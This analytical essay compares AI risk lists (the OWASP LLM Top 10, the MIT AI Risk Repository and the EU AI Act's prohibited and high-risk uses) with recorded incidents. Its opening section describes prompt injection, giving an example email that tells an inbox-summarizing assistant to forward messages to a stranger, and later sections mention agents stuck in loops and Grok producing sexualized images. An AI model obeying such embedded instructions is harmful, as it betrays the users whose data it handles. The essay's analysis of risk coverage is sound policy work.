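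### Prompt injection and the defense effect

In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions contained in something it reads, against the developer's wishes. For example, an assistant summarizing someone's inbox might open a message containing instructions to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk for the third edition in a row, although it would not have made the list based on recorded incidents alone.

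OWASP attributes the difference to the defense effect. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes its report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Measles is also rare in countries that vaccinate against it, but in that case doctors know the vaccine is responsible because cases return where vaccination falls.

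The accounts of the OWASP data contain no comparison of that kind. A good one would measure the rate of injection incidents in both well-defended and poorly defended applications. Another would track the rate over several years as defenses spread, but the 2026 edition is the first with a count. Researchers could also attack the same applications with their defenses on and off, which would at least show how many of those attacks the defenses stop.

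The low number has other possible explanations. Prompt injection is a means of attack, but victims notice the result, such as a leaked file or a deleted database. If a classifier labels each incident only by its result, an injection that leaks customer records counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure. Some attacks may go undetected. The voters may also overrate a risk that has topped the list since it began.

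The defense effect is also hard to reconcile with other statements about prompt injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. If injection often succeeds, the low count must come from containment, meaning limits on what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Yet Excessive Agency, which is largely a lack of such limits, ranked high in the incident record. These facts are compatible if attackers concentrate on companies with good containment while careless companies harm themselves without any attacker, but that explanation needs evidence.

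The defense effect probably explains part of the gap, since security teams spend heavily on this problem. But voters could make the same argument about any risk they fear that does not appear in the record. A project that accepts the argument should require separate evidence of the defenses for every entry. Otherwise, data will change the list only where voters are willing to be corrected.

A better argument for leaving prompt injection in first place is that many readers of the list are about to build a new application, which will start with no defenses. They need to know how much harm an attack would do if they ignored it, rather than how much it does to companies that have spent years preparing.

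### Misinformation in the vote and in the record

On this list, misinformation means false or misleading output credible enough to influence a person or another program. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record. After weighting, it rose from ninth to seventh.

Invicti attributes the low vote to an outdated view of how people use models. The 2025 entry was mostly about readers who trusted a fluent answer too much. By 2026, a model's answer often went straight into another system. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant files an urgent report about a vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

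Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) offers another explanation, that security practitioners are used to looking for attackers and these cases have none. This is plausible. If it is right, polling more security engineers would not help, because they would share the same habit and agree with one another, much as the newspapers in Eugene and New Bedford did. People who handle customer complaints or check legal citations might have voted differently.

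But the record may exaggerate misinformation. Anyone can see that a chatbot has given a false answer and report it with a screenshot, while a company may never notice that someone has copied its data. Databases built on news reports skew the record further. A count also treats all incidents alike, so ten incidents that each waste an engineer's afternoon count for more than the theft of one customer database. Mend.io says that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker, but the data don't support this because they measure the number of incidents, not their cost. Misinformation's rise of two places may be too small or about right, and telling which would require a measure of severity.

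Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the record measures what has caused harm. The two agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency, and in both cases the agreement is better evidence than either source alone.

### What a fixed length costs

An invented example shows how much a list of ten can hold. Suppose there are 40 risks, and their harm falls in proportion to rank: the worst does 1 unit of harm, the next 1/2, then 1/3, and so on down to 1/40. A list that correctly picks the ten worst covers

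(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40) = 2.93 / 4.28

or about 68 percent of the harm. Another ten places would raise this to 84 percent. If all 40 risks were equally harmful, the first ten would cover only 25 percent, so a short list makes most sense where a few risks dominate.

Choosing the wrong risks can reduce a list's coverage nearly as much as having too few places. In this example, if the ten-item list includes the eleventh-worst risk instead of the second-worst, its coverage drops from 68 to 59 percent. That loss is more than half of what the list would gain from ten more places.

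OWASP defends the list's length mainly by arguing that people read short lists. The July newsletter described the intended audience as people with too much information and too little attention. The invented numbers give this argument some support. If readers who give up on a Top 20 learn nothing from it, it does less good than a Top 10 once about 19 percent of readers give up. OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads of the latest edition in its first 48 hours, which shows demand but not how many people read the whole list.

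A longer list would not make up for a risk's missing nomination, as a second invented example shows. Suppose each risk's score is 75 percent of its share of the votes plus 25 percent of its share of the incidents. Risk A is on the ballot and has 8 percent of the votes and 2 percent of the incidents, so it scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. Risk B was not on the ballot and has no votes, but it caused 20 percent of the incidents, more than any other risk. It scores 0.25 × 20 = 5 and finishes behind A. B would need more than 26 percent of the incidents to overtake A. If the classifiers have no group for B, they will assign its incidents to other risks or to none, and B will score zero.

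OWASP makes it easy to get a risk on the ballot. Its 2024 instructions for proposing an entry were to fill in a template, with no limits on ideas. This works for risks that someone in the community has thought of, but it helps less with risks that only outsiders encounter, or that have caused incidents no one has connected.

### Wider entries and a separate list

The project has also made room by widening existing entries. System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which covers everything an application shows the model but not the user, including descriptions of its tools and company policies. According to Citadelo, the document grew from 46 pages to 122 while the list stayed at ten entries.

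Widening an entry can make it so vague that any later incident counts as covered, but much of the new text here is concrete. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover the hidden context, and to keep passwords and access tokens out of it. Developers who read that advice know what to change, but they won't find it on a training slide that lists only the ten titles.

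A broad entry can also seem to cover a scenario it doesn't. In the comments that ReversingLabs collected, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security lists an agent caught in a loop under Unbounded Consumption, and recommends budgets, timeouts and limits on the number of steps. The hospital's booking agent was in a loop too, but that entry is about cost, and the hospital was concerned about a patient with cancer. If the booking agent and the insurer's agent exchanged one message a day, they would stay under any reasonable spending cap for years.

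The separate list for agents leaves room for more threats, since there are now 20 places instead of ten. The original list covers models that serve as components inside an application, and the agentic list covers models that act, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) advises companies to use both. Classifying systems takes some work, because a chatbot can move from the first category to the second when a developer connects it to the company calendar. Mend.io sensibly suggests sorting components by what they can do before deciding which list applies.

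### The web Top 10's reserved places

By contrast, OWASP's Top 10 for web applications, which Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* dates back to 2003, relies more on data than on opinion. For the 2021 edition, data from more than 40 organizations determined eight of the ten categories. OWASP reserved the other two for risks that practitioners chose in a survey.

The survey exists because the data lag behind new weaknesses. Researchers have to discover a weakness, and toolmakers have to build tests for it, before it can show up in large numbers of test results. In 2021 the survey added server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address it should not, although it was still fairly rare in the data. When Wilson's team surveyed practitioners for the language model list in 2024, he said in an interview reposted by malware.news that he too wanted to hear about emerging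 risks that the data might not show.

The language model list has the opposite weakness, because opinion dominates it and harms that voters overlook can stay low on the list or off it. OWASP could apply the web list's remedy in reverse by reserving the tenth place for the largest group of incidents that matches no other entry, regardless of votes. In the invented example with 40 risks, giving up the tenth-worst risk lowers coverage by about 2 percentage points, while adding a missing second-worst risk raises it by about 12. Reserving the place would be worthwhile if it had better than a one-in-five chance of catching an omission of that size.

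## The MIT AI Risk Repository compared with recorded harms

OWASP's volunteers had to leave risks out because their list had only ten places. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a free online database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, has no length limit and held 1,725 risks in March 2026. When it lacks a risk, the main reason is that its makers collect risks from published lists, so they can add one only after somebody else has written it down.

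### How the repository collects risks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI risk repository* how they found these lists, which they call frameworks. In April 2024 they searched academic databases for documents that classify the risks of AI, then followed citations and asked experts for more, which gave them 17,288 records. Software that learned from their decisions showed them the most promising records first, and they stopped after screening 7,945 by title and abstract, when they were no longer finding relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 experts and visitors to the website had recommended another 122, and the team kept 31 of these, for a total of 74.

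The MIT AI Risk Repository lists every category and subcategory of risk from each framework it covers, in the original wording. The frameworks often list the same dangers, so many of the 1,725 entries are near-repeats.

The repository sorts its entries in two ways. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Its Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For example, a fraudster's use of a cloned voice is human-caused, intentional and post-deployment, and its subdomain is "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". About 13 percent of the entries did not fit the Domain Taxonomy because they lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

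The causal sorting shows one possible gap. About 62 percent of entries concern harms after deployment, and only 13 percent concern harms before it, such as those that arise while a company is still building a model. Slattery and colleagues warn that this focus could hide threats from development. They acknowledge that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe each kind of harm is, which they did not measure.

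The MIT AI Risk Repository based its Domain Taxonomy on a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The researchers tried to sort the collected risks into its six areas, changed the taxonomy wherever risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories settled. The final version keeps those six areas, renamed and broadened, and adds a seventh for failures and limitations of AI systems. The original six could have survived because of anchoring or because they were a good starting point, as with OWASP's surviving entries. This process did force the researchers to add categories when risks did not fit, but they only tried to fit risks that were already in print.

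### The late arrival of multi-agent risk

When the repository opened in August 2024, Slattery and colleagues divided its domains into 23 subdomains. None was for multi-agent risk, meaning harm that arises when several AI systems interact. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long study by Hammond and colleagues. That spring the repository's makers added the study to their collection and made multi-agent risk the 24th subdomain.

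*The AI Risk Repository*, a preprint first posted in 2024 and revised in spring 2025, relies heavily on Hammond and colleagues to describe the new subdomain. The description covers three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. In one example of poor coordination, driving models trained on either American or Indian conventions for making way for an ambulance blocked traffic in 77.5 percent of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing a path.

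This description would have helped the hospital whose booking agent got stuck in a loop with the insurer's agent. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organizations use the subdomains as a checklist. At a workshop in January 2025, that checklist would have had no row prompting anyone to ask about the insurer's software, but a year later it would have had one.

In this case the makers acted within months, but other additions took longer. The version history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) shows that they added a UK government paper on frontier AI, written for a 2023 summit, only in December 2025. They also added a 2024 research agenda by Anwar and colleagues, which covers safety failures among multiple agents, that month. The makers had planned quarterly updates for 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), but published two.

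The repository's rules for including documents also affect which risks it lists. Its makers exclude documents that are not in English, that cover one industry or country, or that deal with only one category of risk. They added the last rule after registering their review plan. The rule is sensible because a paper that divides unfair decisions into thirty types would fill the database with entries on one subject. But specialists are often the first to describe a new risk, and they do so in a document about that risk alone. Hammond and colleagues' study is such a document, and a strict reading of the rule would have excluded it.

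The repository's makers were less flexible about AI welfare, the question of whether some AI systems might be sentient and deserve moral consideration. Slattery and colleagues cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long and colleagues, in arguing that the subject needs attention, but they did not include that paper among their 74 frameworks. Only two of the 74 mention AI welfare. The first was a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues, and the second, a taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, came nine years later, in 2025. The subject's rarity in the collection is evidence of what general-purpose lists cover, but a poor measure of how much philosophers and AI researchers have written about it.

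### What merging lists can find

The frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. More than three quarters of the frameworks address the safety and failures of AI systems, while 7 percent include multi-agent risk and 3 percent include AI welfare.

(The preprint gives the highest coverage as 19 subdomains, for a 2024 catalog by Gipiškis and colleagues at the AI Standards Lab. Its table marks 20 for them, however. The totals seem to leave out the new multi-agent column, since Hammond and colleagues' study, which has a mark only there, has a total of zero.)

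Even the best framework therefore misses four subdomains, and an organization that adopts an average one misses two thirds of them. Merging lists is an obvious remedy, and it works well for common risks. Suppose an editor picks ten of the 74 frameworks at random and combines them. Well over half of the frameworks cover leaks of private information, so the combined list will almost certainly include it. Multi-agent risk, which about five frameworks cover, has roughly an even chance of getting in. AI welfare, which two cover, gets in unless both of those frameworks are among the 64 that the editor did not pick. Its chance is

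1 − (64 × 63) / (74 × 73) ≈ 0.25

or about one in four, where the fraction is the chance that the editor picks neither framework.

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines 74 frameworks, so it leaves out any risk that appears in none of them. Slattery and colleagues warn in the preprint that they may have missed risks "overlooked by our source materials".

The 74 frameworks are also not fully independent of one another. Of the 65 in the collection in spring 2025, 27 were reviews of existing literature, and another 25 did not explicitly describe their method. Three came from Weidinger and colleagues, who revised the same taxonomy over several years. When a dozen frameworks include the same risk, some may have taken it from the others.

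Two of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 are more promising sources of new risks because they are based on recorded events. Li and colleagues built a taxonomy from 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie, at the research organization MITRE, built one from 135 incidents involving chatbots. A taxonomy built this way can include harms that nobody predicted.

### Model cards, research and recorded incidents

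*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 967 risks from the repository, which it treats as the concerns of researchers, with two other sources. The first is model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from these cards. The second is the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025. They sorted the risks and incidents from all three sources into the repository's seven domains.

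| Domain | Developers' model cards | Repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | } about 40% together | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 37% | } | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

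(The 40 percent is what remains after subtracting the repository's other shares from 100.)

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. They suggest that these harms depend on human behavior, which is hard for researchers to predict and even harder for developers.

On other points, what developers write about risk matches the recorded incidents better. Most of it concerns bias and technical failure, which account for just over half of the incidents. In one, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

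Researchers also deserve some credit for foreseeing malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15 percent of the incidents, more than any other kind of misuse. Weidinger and colleagues listed this risk in 2022 as one they anticipated but had not yet observed from language models. It is hard to call the subject overlooked, though a bank could not have learned what to change from the heading alone.

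### Whether a low share is a blind spot

A subject's share of a list doesn't show whether the list omits anything. Malicious use makes up 17 percent of the repository's 967 risks, or about 164 entries. To find an omission, someone would have to check, for each incident, whether any of those entries describes it closely enough to act on, which Rao and colleagues did not set out to do.

Because the shares add up to 100 percent, changing one changes the others. Deleting every entry on socioeconomic and environmental harm would raise malicious use from 17 to about 21 percent of the repository (17/82). That nearly matches its 22 percent share of incidents, even though the repository would contain nothing new about fraud. The same deletion would raise misinformation only from 6 to about 7 percent, still well below its 13 percent share of incidents, so that gap depends less on what else the repository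 includes.

A small share of entries can still be enough, since a single clear entry on false answers from chatbots could cover a hundred incidents. The number of entries also partly reflects how finely authors divide a subject. In the preprint's figures, false or misleading information and multi-agent risk each make up 3 percent of the repository's entries. But 37 percent of frameworks cover false or misleading information, while only 5 percent cover multi-agent risk, whose share comes largely from one detailed study.

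The comparison is also difficult because the repository's makers labeled its entries by hand, while Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the incidents. When they tested GPT-4o on the repository's entries, it agreed with the human labels 83 percent of the time. Its disagreements were concentrated in three domains. It put 32 entries under malicious use and 26 under misinformation when people had filed them elsewhere.

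Each of these figures is about 3 percent of the repository. If GPT-4o favored these domains to the same degree when labeling incidents, that could account for up to 3 points of the 5-point gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use, and up to 3 points of the 7-point gap on misinformation. The true effect is probably smaller, since GPT-4o will also have moved some items out of these domains. Rao and colleagues argue that many disagreements were not errors, because a risk can belong to several domains. That is fair, but it also means a gap of a few points may reflect a choice between two reasonable labels. They later reviewed the labels in their catalog by hand and found less than 1 percent wrong, but that catalog contains the developers' risks, not the incidents.

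The gap between developers and incidents on malicious use, 4 percent against 22, is too wide for any of this to explain. The wording of the cards supports the same conclusion. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk as "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that this could apply to many harms and does not help anyone prevent them. Although the entry is on the list, it counts as an omission because a reader would not know what to do differently after reading it.

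### Slow harms and the news

The incident data are also biased because they come from media reports. Contributors submit the reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group them by event. The 869 incidents are based on 4,406 reports. A harm is therefore much more likely to be recorded if it happened on a particular day, affected an identifiable person, and interested a journalist. A fake video of a US congressman meets all three conditions, while a gradual fall in illustrators' earnings or a person's growing emotional reliance on a chatbot meets none.

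This bias probably lowers the share of incidents classed as socioeconomic harm (4 percent) or overreliance (2 percent), and it may raise the share classed as malicious use, since deepfake scams make good news stories. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage may have skewed the database.

They also defend researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm as "forward-looking". Systemic harms, they argue, take longer to appear, are harder to trace and are less likely to make the news. They say much the same of overreliance, which could be an early sign of new kinds of mistakes at work. The argument is good up to a point, since a catalog whose shares exactly matched past incidents would be a poor guide to anything new.

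But the defense makes it difficult for researchers to be wrong, because it treats writing more about a harm than the incidents seem to justify as foresight, and writing less as a blind spot. OWASP's explanation for the scarcity of prompt injection incidents had a similar weakness. Both explanations need to be tested against evidence from outside the incident record. Wage statistics, electricity use and repeated tests of workers' skills could show whether the slow harms are arriving, and none of these depends on whether journalists are interested.

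A gap is hard to interpret without such evidence. Researchers give equal space to leaks of private information and attacks on AI systems, at 6 percent each, but leaks account for 7 percent of incidents and attacks for 1 percent. Researchers may be overrating attacks, defenses may be stopping them, or companies may not be disclosing the ones that succeed.

### How copying spreads gaps

Developers often fill in the risk section of a model card by copying an earlier one. Of the 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96 percent of those sections were exact duplicates. Most were duplicates because the developers had not filled in the website's template, which was still on 52,983 cards. Excluding these and other cards with no real content leaves 9,668, of which about 72 percent had the same text as another card and only 2,672 had unique text.

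Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse the risk section of its model card. This saves time, and much of the text will still be true, but an adapted model can have new risks. If someone trains a general image model further to produce convincing portraits, the original card may omit the risk of fake identities, and a copied risk section would omit it too. A reader who sees the same list on fifty cards may also think that fifty developers assessed the risks and agreed.

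Copying affects the comparison because Rao and colleagues counted repeated mentions to capture how often developers report each risk. A few popular cards could therefore have a large effect on the results. The distortion may be small for the largest domains, since bias and technical failure also make up 44 and 37 percent of their catalog of 2,863 unique risks.

People now copy from the repository too. Its website lists other organizations that have built tools and frameworks on it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) that MIT researchers have used taxonomies of this kind to map more than 1,000 governance documents. For most users this is an improvement, because the repository gives them 24 subdomains to consider, compared with eight in an average framework.

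A gap in the repository, or in an old copy of it, can spread to other catalogs that use it. The AI Incident Database automatically labels its incidents with the repository's Domain Taxonomy, but its description of that taxonomy still gives 23 categories, the number before the repository added multi-agent risk. If the labels follow that description, the database would put an incident like the hospital's in a different category. Anyone who then counted multi-agent incidents in the database would find none, and might reasonably decide that the risk did not need its own category.

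## The EU AI Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses

The MIT repository can list any kind of risk once somebody has published it. Legislators must also decide what kind of thing a law will list, such as uses, products or companies, and the list then excludes anything of a different kind. The European Union's AI Act is mainly organized by use. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, such as using AI to read employees' emotions at work. Annex III lists high-risk uses, for which companies may sell AI systems if they meet certain requirements. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes.

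Since the Act's first draft in April 2021, legislators have twice had to add something important that the lists did not cover: general-purpose models, and AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### Sorting AI by its use

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had good reasons to list uses. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) gives the aim as addressing "the risks associated with certain uses of such technology". It also notes that the European Council, where national leaders meet, had asked for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk, which a list provides. A list also suits a program that has one use, known to its maker, such as ranking job applicants.

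*General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that the draft AI Act relied heavily on a system's intended purpose. That purpose influenced whether the system counted as high-risk. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could write a poem, summarize a contract or rank job applicants, but OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks.

Suppose a city keeps a list of its dangerous road junctions, and a manufacturer sells a batch of cars with weak brakes. The cars crash at junctions all over the city. Officials can survey more junctions, and do it more carefully, but the brakes will never appear on the list because it only covers junctions.

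The draft did cover general-purpose models indirectly. A small company selling a hiring tool built on GPT-3 would have had to meet the requirements, because hiring was a listed use. It would have been responsible for a model whose training it had not controlled, while OpenAI, which could have corrected a bias once for all its customers, would have had no such duties. This was an omission in the sense used here, since no entry would have required OpenAI's safety staff to do anything.

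### Objections before ChatGPT

Researchers and campaigners saw the problem within months. In August 2021, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues told the Commission in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* that its way of identifying high-risk systems might need to adapt over time. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked for a risk assessment covering all of a system's intended uses, citing GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with bombs and shootings.

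National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, took up the subject soon afterwards. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, added an article on general-purpose systems to its first partial compromise text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). France continued the work after taking over the chair in January 2022. In May the institute argued that these systems could spread to new areas much faster than the EU could pass new laws, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022). In October ten civil society organizations signed an open letter asking for duties on the systems' developers, who had the money and expertise to meet them.

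The Council's October draft, quoted in Mozilla (2022), defines a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation or image recognition. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts that the Council published its position six days later, with a new section on general-purpose AI. Governments had been negotiating that section for about a year, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted it.

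ChatGPT probably made legislators stricter. After its release, the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* quoted experts who called for the law to cover ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot. The European Parliament then added duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build. It also defined a general-purpose system by what it could do, as one adaptable to applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". The Council's definition still depended on what the provider intended.

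The April 2021 draft left out models like GPT-3 partly because of timing. GPT-3 was less than a year old, few people outside the field had used it, and the public could comment on the draft only after the Commission had published it. The decision to list uses rather than models probably explains most of the rest. A drafter who had thought of GPT-3 would have had no category for it, and adding one would have meant changing the plan that national leaders had asked for. Only the Commission's internal drafts could show whether anyone there suggested doing so.

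### A chapter for models

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), kept the lists of uses and added a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models themselves. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause across society. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and the duties in this chapter began to apply on August 2, 2025, more than four years after the draft and almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Developers of models already on the market got until August 2027.

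The general-purpose category also has a gap. ESM3 is an AI model that works with proteins instead of ordinary language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that its legal status is unclear because the Commission's guidelines on what counts as general-purpose include a language requirement. It proposes that the Commission drop this requirement or add a test for models that perform many distinct tasks within one specialized field. The Commission could make either change alone, since its guidelines are not binding.

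### How long an addition takes

Changing the lists of uses is harder, and how much harder depends on the list.

| Change | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Add a high-risk use within one of the eight areas | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Three months for objections, or six if either asks for longer, plus the time to prepare the change |
| Add a ninth area | The Parliament and Council, by a new law | The Commission need not review the areas until August 2028, and then every four years |
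| Add a prohibited practice | The Parliament and Council, by a new law | About a year for the only addition so far, from the Commission's bill to the start of the ban |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a high-risk use to the Act's Annex III only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It cannot add a use outside those areas, however dangerous the use is. Tenant screening may qualify, since it arguably belongs under essential services. Respondents to a Commission consultation complained that Annex III did not clearly cover it, according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). How quickly the Commission adds uses matters less for now, because the requirements for Annex III uses do not apply until December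 2, 2027.

Under Article 112, the Commission must also check every year whether either list needs amending. That check does not cover the areas themselves. A harmful use that falls outside every area can therefore go unlisted for longer than an equally harmful use missing from an existing area.

### Sexual images made without consent

The 2024 version of Article 5 did not mention "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Legislators almost certainly knew about them. According to Euronews (2026), such apps first became popular in 2017, four years before the Commission's draft.

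Lawmakers may have thought other rules were enough. The Act already required people to label deepfakes, and a separate 2024 EU directive treated sharing sexual deepfakes without consent as a crime. But a "made with AI" label does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing the picture around, and punishing the person who shared it does not stop a company from selling the app that made it. The Act covered deepfakes in general but did not prohibit these apps, so a developer reading Article 5 in 2024 would have found no reason to withdraw one.

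In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users created a flood of sexualized images of women and girls and shared them on X. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban. They had an unusual opportunity to get one quickly because the Commission had proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act in November 2025. The Parliament included the ban in its position on the bill, which it adopted on March 26, 2026, by 569 votes to 45, and negotiators reached a deal with the Council on May 7. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

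The ban began a little over eleven months after the scandal and about nine years after the apps became popular. It would probably have taken longer if a bill had not already been under way, since the original Act took more than three years from draft to adoption.

Grok also showed the limits of listing intended uses. It is a general-purpose chatbot, so a ban only on apps meant for undressing people in images would have missed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the sale of a system if its maker intends it to produce such images or images of child sexual abuse. It therefore also bans the sale of a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if anyone could foresee it producing these images repeatedly and without significant technical changes. A company can no longer avoid the ban just by describing its product as a general image editor.

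### What the annual review found

The Commission's first annual review also identified this gap, but it came out too late to start the process. Commission staff consulted national governments in May and June 2025. Most of those present saw no need to add prohibitions, and nine sent written statements agreeing. They reasoned that the existing bans had applied only since February and that nobody was enforcing them yet. This is a good reason to delay judging whether the bans work, but a weaker one for leaving the list unchanged, because governments did not need experience of enforcing Article 5 to notice that it omitted nudification apps.

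A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses. Just over 10 percent asked for new prohibitions, and several mentioned tools that make nude images. The European Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so its figures overstate how many respondents judged it complete.

The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, which the OECD had collected largely from news reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 percent, or some 1,100 incidents, called for closer study, and about two thirds of these, including sexual deepfakes, were potentially relevant to Article 5. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities could not apply to these deepfakes, because the images do not manipulate the victims into harmful behavior.

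Both the incident records and the public had pointed to the omission by July 2025, five months before the Grok scandal. The Commission's report is dated May 20, 2026, thirteen days after negotiators agreed on the ban. Commission staff may have shared the findings earlier, but the report was published too late to serve as a warning.

The incidents support the lists in other respects. Negotiators had finished their work on the Act by the end of 2023, so this was close to a test of fixed lists against later events. A substantial share of the incidents in the high-risk areas matched uses already in Annex III, including facial recognition of suspects, automated screening of job applicants, and an algorithm that flagged people receiving housing benefits for fraud. The Commission gave no exact proportions because the incident summaries were often too short to classify precisely, so nobody can calculate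 a hit rate from the report.

Political disinformation was the largest gap it described in the high-risk areas. A significant number of incidents involved disinformation, which falls under the area of democratic processes, but no listed use clearly covers it. The Commission chose to monitor disinformation, along with companion chatbots, most of which fit none of the listed uses.

### The Code of Practice

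The chapter on models led to a more open list. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they are meeting their duties under that chapter. Its safety section names four systemic risks that signatories that develop the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

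Signatories must also list other ways the model could threaten public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what they know about the model and about incidents involving similar models. They must then analyze the nature and sources of each risk, decide which risks are systemic, and write scenarios for the systemic ones. An appendix gives examples to start from, including major accidents, harm to mental health and intimate images made without consent.

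This is better than a catch-all entry, because a company has to name the other risks and write down how they might happen. If Tversky and Koehler are right, spelling them out should also make people take them more seriously. But the developer decides which risks count as systemic, and a company about to release a popular feature has a reason to decide that the feature's risks don't.

The public can see little of how companies use the process, since signatories send their full reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Grok scandal is a discouraging sign. xAI had signed the safety part of the code in 2025, and its appendix named the very harm that followed. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI left that risk off its list, listed it but decided it was not systemic, or recognized it and took too few precautions. (Many developers also publish safety frameworks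 with risk categories of their own, which are easier to examine.)

The code also has less legal force than the lists. The European Parliament and Council note in the 2026 amendments that such codes "have limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law.

### The case for a closed list

Legislators have good reasons to keep a list of prohibitions closed. A company that breaks the new ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company facing a fine of that size should be able to find out beforehand what is forbidden. Legal certainty was also one of the aims of the 2021 draft, according to the European Parliament's summary, because companies are more willing to invest when they know the rules.

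If Article 5 ended with "any other seriously harmful use", a startup with an app for trying on swimwear could not know whether the app was legal. The actual ban is clearer because its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, exempt cartoonish images and try-on apps that do not expose intimate parts. A government might also use the open-ended version to threaten the makers of an app that produces satirical videos of ministers, and they might withdraw it without waiting for a court to decide. Requiring a new law for each prohibition makes this kind of abuse much harder, partly because passing a law is slow.

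The limits on Annex III also prevent needless additions. Several incidents the Commission reviewed involved cameras that detect traffic offenses or measure crowd size. The Commission left these uses off the list because it judged them less risky than the police uses already on it. A regulator free to add any use that made the news might have required towns with speed cameras to follow rules meant for predicting crime.

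These strong arguments about what the law should punish do not apply to what regulators should look for, because adding a new kind of harm to a watch list does not expose anyone to a fine. The EU could keep Article 5 as a closed list and still publish, every few months, the incidents that match none of its entries. A report in the autumn of 2025 would have made the gap public before Grok's new features arrived.

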